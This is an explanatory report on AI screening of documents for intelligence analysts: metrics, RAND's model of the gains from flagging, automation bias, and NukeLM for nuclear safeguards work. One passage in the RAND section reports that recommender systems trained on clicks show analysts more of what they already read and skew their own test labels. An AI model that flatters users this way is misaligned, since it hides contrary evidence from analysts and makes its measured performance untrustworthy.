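# AI Document Screening for Intelligence and Government Analysts: Productivity Gains and the Role of Human Judgment

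## How AI document screening works and how it is measured

AI document screening uses software to sort a large set of documents so that people read only some of them, or read some of them first. The software scores each document or passage and flags the high scorers for a person to read. Intelligence agencies and government offices use it on material such as technical literature, diplomatic cables and public records. Lawyers who search company files for evidence, and researchers who search databases for relevant studies, do much the same job with similar tools. They also publish their error rates, so much of what outsiders know about the reliability of screening comes from them.

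Agencies screen documents because they cannot read everything. The National Security Agency (NSA), for example, intercepts foreign communications for the US government. Mark Segal, research director at the agency, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis* that the data keep growing steeply while the number of people looking at them stays about the same. David Imbordino, head of the agency's cybersecurity directorate, says in Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) that "volume has always been a problem."

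The gap is easy to underestimate. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, timed people sorting the abstracts of psychology papers and found a pace of 42 to 58 an hour. At that pace 100,000 abstracts would occupy one reader for 1,700 to 2,400 hours, roughly a working year, and abstracts are short. Review capacity, the number of items people have time to read in a given period, falls far below that in most offices. So the usual alternative to machine screening is to leave most of the pile unread. An analyst who reads a random tenth of it finds about a tenth of what matters, and a screen that misses a fifth of the relevant documents can still beat that comfortably. (RAND, a US research organization, has modeled what flagging gains an analyst.)

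### From scanned page to human decision

The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US government, has a toolkit called OnPrem.LLM for files such as a 40-page engineering report that arrives as a scan. The toolkit runs on an organization's own machines, even on networks with no outside connection. Maiya (2025) describes its parts in *Generative AI for FFRDCs* (federally funded research and development centers).

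The software first converts the scan to text. Optical character recognition (OCR) reads the page images, and separate routines extract the tables. Errors at this stage carry through to later steps. If OCR garbles the name of an alloy, for example, a search for that alloy will probably miss the report. The toolkit then splits the text into sentences, paragraphs or longer passages, because one important paragraph can have little effect on a single score for all 40 pages. But splitting can remove context that the scoring model needs. A passage about "the device" may be routine or alarming depending on a definition three pages earlier, which the model doesn't see when it scores the passage.

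In the next step, scoring, a user can write a single instruction on one screen of the toolkit, run it on every passage of a document and export the answers to a spreadsheet. AISysRev, a University of Helsinki tool for screening research papers, processes the titles and abstracts of 100 to 300 papers a minute, according to Huotala, Kuutila and colleagues (2026) in *AISysRev*.

The system flags each item that scores above a threshold, which someone has to choose. In *Towards LLM Accelerated Rapid Reviews for Software Tool Discovery*, Nyyssölä, Mazhar and colleagues (2026) ran 3,233 papers through AISysRev, sorted them by score, and set the threshold at 0.90, where the curve of scores began to drop, which left 569 papers. Kataoka, Banno and colleagues (2026), in *TiAb Review Plugin*, present a browser tool for medical reviews in which the user adjusts the threshold with a slider and sees how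 many records each setting would keep.

The flagged items form a queue, usually with the highest scores on top. A reviewer opens an item, reads the flagged passage and decides whether it matters. In many systems, that decision feeds back into the scoring. Kataoka and colleagues' tool, for example, has a mode that retrains after every decision and reorders the remaining records. The reviewer stops after a set number of irrelevant records in a row, or when a statistical test indicates that the search has probably found a target share of the relevant records, such as 99%.

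Maiya writes that language models can cut the time needed to sort public comments into categories from weeks to minutes, but offers no timings. Even if the claim holds, it concerns throughput, the number of pages or documents processed per hour. An office cares more about net time saved, which is the time the work took without AI minus the time people still spend preparing, checking and correcting.

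### Three ways to produce a score

Segal's account of the NSA's practice describes fairly how a classifier works: a trained person labels a subset of the documents as important or unimportant, a model learns from the labels, and the model then sorts a much larger collection. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) tested this method on 45,004 documents from an archive on the US opioid industry. A classifier trained on 2,000 relevance decisions by junior contract lawyers did about as well as Relativity aiR, a commercial tool built on a language model. Once the documents were in numerical form, training and running the classifier took eight seconds on ordinary hardware.

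Labels are the expensive part of building a classifier, which is trained to reproduce the judgments of whoever supplied them. The contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that a subject expert later judged relevant. Surprisingly, the classifier trained on their labels agreed with the expert slightly more than they did, perhaps because it averaged out their individual mistakes. Segal also notes that classifiers do badly on material unlike their training data. That should worry an agency looking for something new, since it will have few or no past examples to train on.

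Ranking by similarity needs no labels, only a query or a sample document. The system turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and ranks documents by how close their embeddings are to that of the query or sample. It can match "spectacles" to "glasses", which keyword search cannot do, but its failures are less obvious. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) created 50,000 short documents listing things that invented people like, then asked simple questions such as "who likes X?", each with two correct documents. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their top 100 results.

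The cause is partly geometric. Suppose a system must be able to return any possible set of *k* documents out of *n*, with a score gap of at least 2γ between the chosen documents and the rest. Then the number of dimensions *d* in its embeddings has to satisfy

*d* ≥ ln C(*n*, *k*) / ln(1 + 1/γ),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of such sets. With a million documents and γ = 0.1, sets of 100 need at least 425 dimensions and sets of 1,000 need 3,296. The largest embeddings in research have around 4,096, and in the experiments of Weller and colleagues even vectors fitted directly to the test answers needed several times the theoretical minimum. Keyword search came close to a perfect score on the same task, then lost nearly 90% of its performance on a small version in which synonyms replaced the original words.

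Similarity models also favor short documents, early mentions and literal matches, as Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*. When several of these biases combined, the models ranked the document containing the answer above a decoy without it in fewer than 10% of cases. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes some outlier documents that can never be the closest match to any query. For an analyst looking for something unusual, those may be the documents that matter. Garg and Shiragur (2026) show in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that giving each document several embeddings helps, and many systems use similarity only for a first pass.

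A language model can instead read each text against written criteria. In AISysRev, the user uploads a spreadsheet of titles and abstracts, writes criteria for what to include and exclude, and picks one or more models. For each paper, each model returns a yes or no, a rating from 1 to 7, and a probability between 0 and 1. The tool can then rank the papers by average probability. The user doesn't have to label any papers first, but can add worked examples.

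Users have to write criteria that match what they mean, and the models' mistakes cluster where that is hard. The tool's developers tested it on 137 papers for a review of time pressure in software engineering. They classed 107 as clear exclusions and 6 as easy inclusions, and the models handled both groups well. The other 24 were borderline. Models often kept papers that mentioned time pressure only as background, and often rejected a paper on hackathons that reported an effect of time pressure near the end of its abstract.

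Changing the model can also change the results, even when the criteria stay the same. Kataoka and colleagues gave a series of models the same instruction to include a paper when in doubt. Gemini 3.0 Flash found 96.1% of the relevant papers, while the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash found 88.9%, with fewer false alarms. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 raised the newer model's figure to 97.5%. An office that upgraded its model without changing the threshold would have missed more relevant documents. The subject matters even more than the model, at least for the 2025 generation. *SESR-Eval* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2025) tested nine models on 24 literature reviews and found larger differences between reviews than between the leading models.

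### Counting hits and misses

All the standard measures come from one table. In the opioid case an expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents and judged 73 of them relevant. The rates that Cormack and Grossman give for the language-model tool, at its more inclusive setting, work out to these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 64 (true positives, TP) | 9 (false negatives, FN) | 73 |
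| Irrelevant | 160 (false positives, FP) | 767 (true negatives, TN) | 927 |
| Total | 224 | 776 | 1,000 |

- Recall, the share of relevant documents that the system flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 64 / 73 = 87.7%.
- Precision, the share of flagged documents that are relevant: TP / (TP + FP) = 64 / 224 = 28.6%.
- Specificity, the share of irrelevant documents that the system leaves unflagged: TN / (TN + FP) = 767 / 927 = 82.7%.
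- Base rate, the share of all documents that are relevant before any screening: (TP + FN) / total = 73 / 1,000 = 7.3%.
- Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct: (TP + TN) / total = 831 / 1,000 = 83.1%.
- Agreement rate, the share of decisions on which the system and a human reviewer match, whichever of them is right: matching decisions / total.

The rarer relevant documents are, the more accuracy reflects how well a system rejects irrelevant ones. A system that flagged nothing would be right about all 927 irrelevant documents and score 92.7%, well above 83.1%, while finding none of the relevant ones. The same problem occurs in real evaluations. In the SESR-Eval data, where 12% of the papers were relevant, one model reached 90% accuracy with a recall of 43%, while rejecting every paper would have given 88% accuracy.

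Precision depends on the base rate too, and this catches people out when they move a tool from a test set to a real archive. Writing *b* for the base rate,

precision = (recall × *b*) / (recall × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*)).

Kataoka and colleagues ran one model configuration on several collections. On a collection where 14.1% of the records were relevant, specificity was 86% and precision was 53%. On another, where 1.8% were relevant, specificity was higher, at 90%, but precision fell to 15% because there were far more irrelevant records for each relevant one. At the recall and specificity in the table above, precision would be about 2.5% in an archive where one document in 200 is relevant, so an analyst would read about 40 flagged documents for each relevant one.

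The rarity of relevant documents also makes recall hard to measure. The expert's 1,000 documents contained only 73 relevant ones, so the 87.7% recall estimate has a 95% confidence interval from 77.9% to 94.2%. If only one document in 200 were relevant, a sample of the same size would contain about five relevant documents.

Like accuracy, an agreement rate can be high even when reviewers miss many relevant documents, and the human reviewer used for comparison may also be wrong. The contract lawyers and the expert agreed on about 90% of the sample (calculated from their published disagreements), even though the lawyers rejected a third of the documents the expert considered relevant. Repeated runs of the same model can also differ. Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice on 1,131 records with identical instructions. The runs agreed on 91.7% of the records, yet 29 of the 316 records that turned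 out to be relevant passed only one of the two runs.

### What is left for the person to do

In the most common arrangement, people read only what the system flags. AISysRev supports this with a ranked list that a reviewer works down from the top, stopping, for example, after ten irrelevant papers in a row. The reviewer can discard the 160 false positives in the table but will never see the 9 false negatives. The reviewer can also discard true positives. In the opioid case, the language-model tool's recall against the expert was 88% when its flags stood unreviewed, but 59.5% when the contract lawyers had the final say on each flag. The lawyers were not necessarily careless, since they drew the line of relevance in a different place than the expert did. The value of a human check depends on how closely the checker's judgment of relevance matches that of whoever will use the result.

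Alternatively, a person can approve each machine decision, including rejections. AISysRev also has a view for this, which shows every paper with the models' suggestions beside it. The reviewer can then catch both wrong inclusions and wrong rejections, but still has to look at every paper, so any time saved must come from deciding faster. The risk is that the reviewer starts approving suggestions without checking them. Kataoka and colleagues address this through the design of their tool. When reviewers move on to full papers, by default it highlights the passages the model relied on and hides the model's verdict.

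Approving a machine's output without checking it is a case of automation bias, which means relying on the output more than its reliability warrants. Psychologists have measured this bias in experiments, and it produces two kinds of mistake. An *omission error* is missing something because the machine did not flag it. A *commission error* is acting on the machine's wrong advice. Both are the reviewer's errors, distinct from the machine's own. A false positive becomes a commission error only if the reviewer accepts it; if the reviewer rejects it, the only harm is the time spent reading. A false negative becomes an omission error when people treat an unflagged document as cleared, which an office does by policy if it reads only flagged documents.

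Finally, people can let the machine's decisions stand and check a sample. The errors they can find depend on whether they sample the documents it kept or the ones it discarded. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), reviewers sensibly read everything the model had kept, which exposes every false positive, and a sample of what it had discarded, which gives an estimate of the false negatives.

Recall can be overstated when a sample isn't weighted to match the full set of documents. To check their screen of 3,233 papers, Nyyssölä and colleagues drew 386 abstracts, half from the 569 papers the models had kept and half from the 2,664 they had discarded, and reported a recall of 90.9%. But the discarded pile was almost five times as large, so the sample underrepresented it. The published rates imply about 18 relevant papers among the 193 discarded ones in the sample, or roughly 250 in the whole pile,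 compared with some 530 relevant papers kept. That puts recall at about 68%. The loss may be tolerable for a quick survey of software tools, but an agency that relied on the higher figure and left its discarded pile unread would miss nearly a third of the relevant documents, rather than the tenth it expected.

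## A RAND model of what flagging gains an analyst

An office deciding whether to use a screening system wants to know how much more its analysts will find in the hours they have, which recall and precision do not measure. Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021) built a simple mathematical model to answer that question in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, written at RAND for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The model applies to what they call information prioritization, which includes any system that steers an analyst toward some items ahead of others, whether images, intercepts or reports.

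The quantities in the model fall into three groups:

- Data: how many items arrive each day, and what share of them is useful (the base rate).
- System: its recall and specificity, or another pair of measures that carries the same information.
- Deployment: what share of the items the analyst reads, and what share of the useful items the analyst finds.

Ish and colleagues assume that more items arrive than the analyst can read, and that the system marks each one as useful or not useful. The analyst first reads the items flagged as useful, in random order, and reads the rest only when those run out. An analyst without the system picks at random from all the items.

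### Why a missed item gets no price

Engineers often choose between classifiers by assigning a value to each of the four possible outcomes (true and false positives, true and false negatives) and picking the classifier with the highest average value. This works for an advertiser, who loses the price of an ad shown to the wrong person and earns the profit on a sale from an ad shown to the right one.

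Ish and colleagues argue that it fails in intelligence work. In their example of a missile warning system at a military base, a false alarm disrupts normal operations, while a missed attack leads to the loss of lives and equipment, and these losses aren't measured in the same units. The loss from a report that an analyst never sees is even harder to measure, because someone would have to know how the report would have changed the analyst's product and how much that change would have affected a decision.

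The RAND model counts a false positive as reading time, which the office already budgets, and a false negative as remaining risk, the number of useful items still unfound when that time runs out. It then gives the return on each hour of reading.

This seems right to me as far as it goes, but the price hasn't disappeared.

A manager who stops paying analysts to read more documents has decided that finding the next relevant one is not worth the cost. The model adds a figure for that cost.

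### The worked example

In the RAND model, an imagery analyst receives 10,000 images a day, ten of them useful, and has time to look at 100. Picking at random, the analyst sees 1% of the images and so finds an average of 0.1 useful images a day, or one every ten days. Ish and colleagues then consider two hypothetical systems that flag images for the analyst. The counts of flagged images below are calculated from the systems' error rates.

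| | Unaided | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | – | 62% | 10% |
| Specificity | – | 98% | 99% |
| Accuracy | – | 98% | 99% |
| Images flagged per day | – | 206 | 101 |
| Useful images among them | – | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| Useful images found by reading 100 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Images read to find 0.1 useful ones | 100 | 3.3 | 10 |

System 1 flags 6.2 of the ten useful images and 2% of the 9,990 useless ones, or about 200. About 3% of the images it flags are therefore useful, so an analyst who reads 100 of them finds three useful ones. With System 2, the analyst finds only one, even though that system has higher accuracy.

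The improvement over unaided reading equals recall divided by the share of items flagged. For System 1 that is 0.62/0.0206, or about 30. When useful items are this rare, the improvement depends heavily on specificity. The language-model tool that Cormack and Grossman tested on opioid documents had much better recall than System 1, at 87.7%, but a specificity of only 82.7%. With those rates it would flag about 1,740 of the 10,000 images, and an analyst who read 100 of them would find 0.5 useful images on average, a fivefold gain over unaided reading. A stricter threshold would increase that gain.

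An office can use the gain from System 1 to find more useful images or to save reading time. If the analyst keeps reading 100 images a day, the office collects 30 times as many finds. If the office keeps the old rate of one find every ten days, the analyst needs to read only 3.3 images a day, which frees almost 97% of the reading time. But the analyst then still finds only 1% of the useful images, which is a very low standard. The 97% is also a gross figure, because the model leaves out the hours of preparation and checking by people. The office can also choose a point in between, such as reading 50 images a day, which halves the reading and yields 1.5 finds a day.

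More reading time helps little once an analyst has reviewed all 206 flagged images. By then the analyst would have found 6.2 of the ten useful images. The other 3.8 are among the 9,794 unflagged images, about one in every 2,600.

### The bent curve and the best threshold

Plotted against the number of items read, the number of finds rises along a straight line, bends once, and continues along a flatter line. Write *N* for the number of items that arrive, *M* for the number read, and λ for the share flagged. The expected number of finds is then

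precision × *M*, when *M* ≤ λ*N*;

precision × λ*N* + *u* × (*M* − λ*N*), when *M* > λ*N*,

where *u* is the share of unflagged items that are useful. The steep slope is the precision, because each flagged item has that chance of being useful. The flat slope is *u*. The bend comes where the flags run out, and its height is the recall.

System 1's slope is 3.0 finds per 100 images before the bend and 0.04 per 100 after it. At a minute per image, a find takes about 33 minutes of reading before the bend and 43 hours after it. Reading 1,000 images a day instead of 206 would raise the finds only from 6.2 to 6.5. An office that needs to find nine of the ten would have to read about 7,400 a day, so it needs a different system, or at least a different threshold.

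Which system is better can depend on how many images the analyst reads. In the worked example, System 1 is better however many they read, because it has both higher precision and higher recall. But a more selective third system, invented here for comparison, with a recall of 30% and a specificity of 99.9%, would flag only 13 images, three of them useful. An analyst who reads 50 images a day would find twice as many useful ones with this system as with System 1. At 100 images a day they would find about the same number with either, and at 206 they would find half as many with the third system.

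Ish and colleagues use the same reasoning to conclude that the threshold should be set so that the system flags exactly as many items as the analyst can read. If it flags more, the analyst picks at random from a pool diluted with lower-scoring items. If it flags fewer, the analyst finishes early and spends the remaining time on randomly chosen unflagged items. System 1 flags 206 images, too many for an analyst who can read 100. Raising its threshold until it flagged 100 would give between 3.0 and 6.2 finds a day, depending on how well its scores separate the useful images from the rest.

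The rule requires that, as the threshold falls and the system flags more items, each additional flag adds less recall than the one before, which makes the curve of recall against the share flagged strictly concave. A scoring system that ranks items sensibly will usually meet this requirement, and engineers can repair stretches of the curve that don't by combining classifiers.

As an illustration, the RAND team trained a language classifier on pairs of questions from the website Quora and set the share of relevant pairs at 15%. An analyst reading 40% of the items would find anywhere from 40% to nearly 100% of the relevant ones, depending on the threshold. With the best threshold, the analyst would find roughly 90% of the relevant items by reading 20% of the total, and nearly all of them by reading 40%. These figures show how the share found rises with the share read, but they make the method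 look too good, because about two in three items flagged at the 20% mark were relevant, compared with three in 100 for the imagery analyst.

The rule also matters less when the queue is sorted by score, because an analyst who reads the top 100 items gets the same 100 that a perfectly set threshold would have flagged. It matters most when the system shows only a yes or no, or when people read flagged items in order of arrival.

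### Testing the assumptions

The assumption that most favors the system is that unaided analysts choose items at random. Analysts know which sensors, places and correspondents tend to produce useful items, and they search by keyword. If an analyst's own picks were useful five times as often as random ones, the analyst would find 0.5 useful images a day without the system, and the gain from System 1 would fall from 30-fold to sixfold. Ish and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false but keep it because it simplifies the mathematics. An office could replace it with its own figure by counting how many useful items its analysts find now.

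Analysts also use judgment on what the system flags. *EMBERS at 4 years* (2016) describes government analysts who used EMBERS, a system that forecast events such as political unrest from public data. They tuned it for high recall, then filtered the alerts with their usual methods. They wanted more flags than they could study closely, which makes sense if an analyst can dismiss most of them at a glance, but the threshold rule assumes that no analyst can.

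The model holds the time per image constant. Flagged images may take longer than average to judge, since the false positives are the useless images that most resemble useful ones. If flagged images took three times as long, the 30-fold gain would shrink to tenfold.

The model also gives every useful item equal weight. Ish and colleagues note that one report may be critical and another merely informative, so finding six of ten useful items could capture most of the value or very little of it. Someone must also decide which items in the training data are useful. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (2023), which examines systems that recommend reports to intelligence analysts, warns against inferring relevance from clicks or ratings. A system trained that way shows analysts more of what they already read, and they may then miss evidence against their conclusions. The biased choices can also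 influence what agencies collect next. Such a system might still score very well on the RAND measure, because its users would have skewed the labels used to test it.

Finally, the model assumes that the reader recognizes every useful item on sight, but people miss some. In a randomized trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, summarized in *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, single readers of research abstracts missed 13% of the relevant studies on average, and pairs of readers missed 3%. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* reports that one inexperienced reviewer missed 3% to 24% of relevant studies, while another missed 11 of 19 in a single review.

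The next table applies those rates to System 1. The calculation is this reference's, not RAND's. It uses miss rates from medical abstracts because those have been measured, though satellite images may be easier or harder to screen.

| Reader misses | Found by reading 100 flagged images | Found by reading all 206 | Still missed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 13% | 2.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
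| 24% | 2.3 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| 58% (11 of 19) | 1.3 | 2.6 | 7.4 |

If the reader misses the same share of useful images with and without the system, the gain remains 30-fold, because both totals fall in the same proportion. But 97 of every 100 flags are false, and a reader who sees that many false flags may start to skim. If the reader recognized 87% of useful images unaided but only 50% with the system, the gain would drop to about 17-fold.

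Reader error also changes where extra hours should go. An office with time for only 100 readings should have one person read 100 flagged images (2.6 finds) rather than have two people read the same 50 (1.5 finds). But once one person has read all 206 flagged images, a second reading of them adds about 0.7 finds, compared with 0.07 for the same effort spent on unflagged images.

The threshold may need to change as well. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modeled an automated alarm and its human monitor as two imperfect detectors whose errors partly overlap. They showed that the best alarm setting for the machine alone is not the best for the pair, and that the right setting depends on the monitor's workload. RAND's rule accounts for how much the analyst can read, but not for how reading many false flags affects the analyst's judgment.

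### Later models of scarce reading time

Designers still often fail to account for the reader's time. *After the Breach* (2024) looked at 11 systems that analyze cybersecurity alerts and found only one that treated the analyst's time as a parameter. Theorists have worked more on the problem, mostly in medicine and public services.

The closest later work is *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026). In its model, an algorithm flags people, flagged people become more likely to request a service, and a limited number of slots goes to requesters at random. When only flagged people make requests, the best threshold produces just enough requests to fill the slots, which is RAND's rule. When unflagged people also make requests and slots are scarce, flagging more people can be better.

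One example in the paper has 100 people and 20 slots, with 10% of unflagged people and 60% of flagged people making requests. Each person's need is scored between 0 and 1. Flagging the 20 neediest people produces exactly 20 requests and serves a total need of 14.0 (calculated from the paper's figures). Flagging 30 produces 25 requests for the 20 slots and serves 14.2, because high-need people take a larger share of the slots. Flagging 40 brings the total back to 14.0. The difference is tiny here, but in another example with scarcer slots, flagging only as many people as there were slots lost up to 40% of the achievable value. Intelligence desks would face a similar problem if flagged items, colleagues' requests and standing assignments competed for the same hours, first come, first served. They would avoid it if the reader always took the highest scores first.

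Chan and colleagues also confirm RAND's warning about standard metrics. They ran simulations using data from eight hospitals in a New York system that was considering a risk score to alert staff to possible sepsis. They compared models by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random true case above a random false one. When each model ran at its best threshold, one with an AUC of 0.806 could lead to up to 22.8% more patients being treated in time than one with an AUC of 0.826.

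*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) gives a different rule from RAND's, for systems that decide the clear cases alone and send the rest to people. To get as many decisions right as possible, people should review the items whose probability of being relevant is closest to 50% and leave the highest-scoring items to the machine. In intelligence work, the highest-scoring items must go to the analyst, because a find is worth nothing until a person reads it. In practice, the two rules often pick the same items. Where one image in 1,000 is useful, hardly any will have a true probability above 50%, so the items closest to 50% are also the highest-ranked ones.

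An office with money to spend can hire more readers or improve the system. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) proves that, for programs that look for the people in greatest need, expanding capacity does far more than improving predictions when capacity is very small. In RAND's example, the two gains are nearly equal. Doubling the analyst's reading to 200 images raises the finds from 3.0 to 6.0, while raising System 1's specificity from 98% to 99% at the same recall raises them to 5.8. Returns to reading eventually diminish, as the bent curve implies and as *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (2026) finds for human checks in general. That paper also assumes that the human check is always right, and leaves imperfect checking to future work.

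These results all come from theory and simulation. No intelligence agency appears to have published reading records that could be used to test the RAND model. Of the model's inputs, an agency with a large unread pile knows least about the two key ones, the base rate and the recall.

### Why "as good as a human" is too narrow a standard

Agencies often ask whether a system performs as well as the people it would replace. Ish and colleagues accept this as a workable minimum standard for tasks people already do. If the machine makes the same errors at the same rate on the same workload, the risk does not change. But the comparison doesn't show how much a better system would be worth, and it can lead agencies to reject systems that would help.

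A classifier has two independent error rates, so to be better than a human however the errors are weighted, it needs both higher recall and higher specificity. System 1 would probably fail this test, since it catches 62% of the useful images, while the single readers in Gartlehner's trial caught 87% of the relevant abstracts. Yet an analyst with perfect judgment and time for 100 images finds 1% of the useful ones unaided and 30% with System 1. The test does not measure this gain because it compares judgment on items that both the human and the classifier have read, and here the analyst will never read 99% of the images.

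Human reviewers, the usual benchmark for automated screening, also make errors, as Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues point out in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (2020).

A person and a machine with equal error rates can also make different errors. Ish and colleagues suggest that people might struggle to spot vehicles in badly lit images, while machines might struggle with crowded ones. If the badly lit images matter more, the overall rates are a poor guide, and the office has to compare performance on each kind of image separately. *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND study for the Air Force, advises analysts to learn the limits of a system's training data so that they can anticipate where the system will fail.

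Checking more products can also harm more analysts, even if the error rates stay the same. Suppose an agency has people check a random sample of its intelligence products for objectivity, and a low mark harms the analyst who wrote the product unless an appeal succeeds. If the agency then uses a machine with the same error rates to check every product, more analysts will receive low marks they don't deserve, and the appeals office will need more staff to correct the mistakes.

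## Searching technical literature for signs of nuclear weapons work

The RAND model treats every item as either useful or useless, but in the search for secret nuclear programs, a paper's usefulness can depend on which country it comes from. A study of how uranium fluorides corrode steel is routine if it comes from a country with a declared enrichment plant, but could be alarming if it comes from one that hasn't declared any.

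The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does much of this searching. States declare their nuclear material and activities to the agency, which checks that the declarations are correct and complete under a system called safeguards. The agency inspects sites, and its analysts also search scientific publications, news, government records, trade databases and social media, according to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024). National intelligence agencies run similar searches but don't have the confidential declarations to compare against.

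According to *Topic Modeling with Natural Language Processing* (Dunlavy, Bisila and colleagues, 2020), a technical paper can reveal a state's capabilities, where it keeps nuclear material or does related research, and which foreign institutions it works with. Some of this information comes from the byline. Exchange Monitor reported that Regine Schuler, an IAEA analyst, told a conference that the agency extracts authors, titles and affiliations from papers and runs link-analysis software on them to identify the countries and institutions involved and the material they use. A screen that scores only the text of an abstract does not use those details.

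Most of what analysts find has an innocent explanation. Burke, Pazdernik and colleagues (2021) point out in *NukeLM* that using or sharing nuclear technology is not in itself a sign of bad intent. Scientists can also pass on sensitive know-how unintentionally through ordinary collaborations. The known cases of secret work are few and unlike each other, so there is little data to train or test a classifier on. Researchers have therefore tested their tools on substitutes such as library subject categories or invented facts, and the results are informative only to the extent that these substitutes resemble real secret work.

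### Keyword searches and topic models

The IAEA's Open-Source Information System continuously collects material from the web, and analysts review, tag and annotate it. To find scientific papers, they rely on search queries that combine many terms. Experts on the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to reprocessing spent fuel, write these queries and have refined them over the years.

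A search for papers that contain "centrifuge" or "rotor" together with "uranium" will miss a paper on vibration in thin steel cylinders at very high speeds if the word "uranium" never appears in it. An analyst's experience helps, but as Parada and colleagues note, the search still depends on each term being present. It can miss papers that use new terminology, are written in other languages, or leave out the telling word. One advantage is that the analyst can always explain why a paper came up.

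Dunlavy and colleagues, at Sandia National Laboratories, tried working from examples instead. Experts choose a few source documents, and the software looks for others on similar topics. In the standard kind of topic model, a topic is a set of words that tend to occur together, and each document is a mixture of topics. The probability of finding word *w* in document *d* is

*p*(*w* | *d*) = Σₖ *p*(*w* | *k*) × *p*(*k* | *d*),

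where *p*(*k* | *d*) is the share of the document that belongs to topic *k*, and *p*(*w* | *k*) is the probability of the word within that topic. The software estimates both from the text alone, without labels. It can then rank papers by how closely their mixtures match those of the experts' examples. The paper on spinning cylinders might surface because it shares "resonance", "fatigue" and "bearing" with a known centrifuge paper.

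A topic model tends to miss subjects that its examples don't cover. If the examples all concern centrifuges, a paper on enriching uranium with lasers may rank low. The model can also miss a single revealing sentence in a long paper about turbines, because one sentence barely changes the paper's mixture of topics. A keyword search would catch that sentence if it contained the right term, so an office would do well to run both.

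The Sandia team set out to compare its methods with analysts' search strings by how well each found the experts' source documents. This is a reasonable check that the software works, but the experts already had those documents, so a method could pass the test without finding anything new. The team's abstract gives no scores. It describes software that groups the retrieved papers by topic and shows their authors' institutions, which gives the reader more help than a plain list of hits.

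### NukeLM, a classifier for nuclear research

Burke and colleagues, most of them at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, published much fuller results for a classifier. They built it in three steps.

1. *Start with a general model.* They took RoBERTa Large, a language model that had learned from web pages and other general text by filling in hidden words.
2. *Continue the training on nuclear and energy research.* They used about 1.5 million abstracts from a US Department of Energy database that covers more than 70 years of work. The software cut the text into segments of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), hid 15% of the tokens, and adjusted the model to predict them. The result is NukeLM. This step needs no labels.
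3. *Fine-tune it to sort papers.* They trained the model further on 198,564 labeled abstracts that it had not seen in the second step. One version gave a yes or no on whether a paper concerned the nuclear fuel cycle. Another assigned it to one of about 60 subject categories.

The second step taught the models some vocabulary. One test sentence described reactors that use heavy water, with the word "water" hidden. The smaller version of RoBERTa ranked "metal" first and gave "water" a probability of 13%. After training on the abstracts, it gave "water" 96%. RoBERTa Large had less room to improve, since it gave "water" 95% before this training.

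The team held back about 200,000 more abstracts for the final test. The table compares NukeLM with RoBERTa Large and with SciBERT, a smaller model trained on scientific papers. All three had the same fine-tuning.

| | RoBERTa Large | SciBERT | NukeLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, fuel cycle or not | 77.2% | 79.1% | 80.4% |
| Precision, fuel cycle or not | 80.0% | 80.6% | 82.7% |
| Accuracy, fuel cycle or not | 95.1% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
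| Accuracy, subject category | 70.6% | 69.7% | 72.0% |

About 11.7% of the labeled abstracts concerned the fuel cycle, so rejecting every abstract would give 88.3% accuracy. At these rates, NukeLM finds about 370 more relevant abstracts per 100,000 screened than RoBERTa Large, with about 300 fewer false positives, but still misses about 2,300 of the 11,700 relevant ones. Burke and colleagues call the gains minor. They could complete only one full run per model, though they doubt that more runs would change the ranking. The extra training on abstracts slightly lowered the recall of both smaller models.

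NukeLM helped more when labels were scarce, but with only 754 labeled abstracts, neither it nor RoBERTa Large did well. Roughly 90 of those abstracts would have been relevant, and an agency looking for covert work would probably have fewer examples than that.

The labels are a bigger problem than the size of the gain. They come from the database's subject categories, nine of which the team counted as related to the fuel cycle. The nine include nuclear fuels, reactors, radioactive waste and nuclear physics, but not materials science or "Military Technology, Weaponry, and National Defense." If NukeLM flagged an abstract in the weaponry category about warhead components, that would count as a mistake. The team also used only the first category listed for each abstract, so a materials paper with nuclear fuels as its second category counted as irrelevant.

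NukeLM's recall of 80% therefore applies to papers that a librarian would classify under nuclear energy in a database of American government research. It doesn't show how many signs of a foreign weapons program the model would catch. Such signs would also be far rarer than one paper in nine. If one paper in 1,000 mattered, the same error rates would give a precision of about 3.5%.

### What followed NukeLM

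In 2023 three US national laboratories demonstrated NukeLM and four other text tools for work like the IAEA's (Stewart, Soto and colleagues, 2023, *Applying Natural Language Processing Techniques to International Safeguards*). One tool distinguishes authors who share a name, which matters when analysts trace people from paper to paper. Another lets a nuclear expert with no machine learning training build a screen from their own judgments. Stewart and colleagues described the agency's collection and analysis as still mostly manual.

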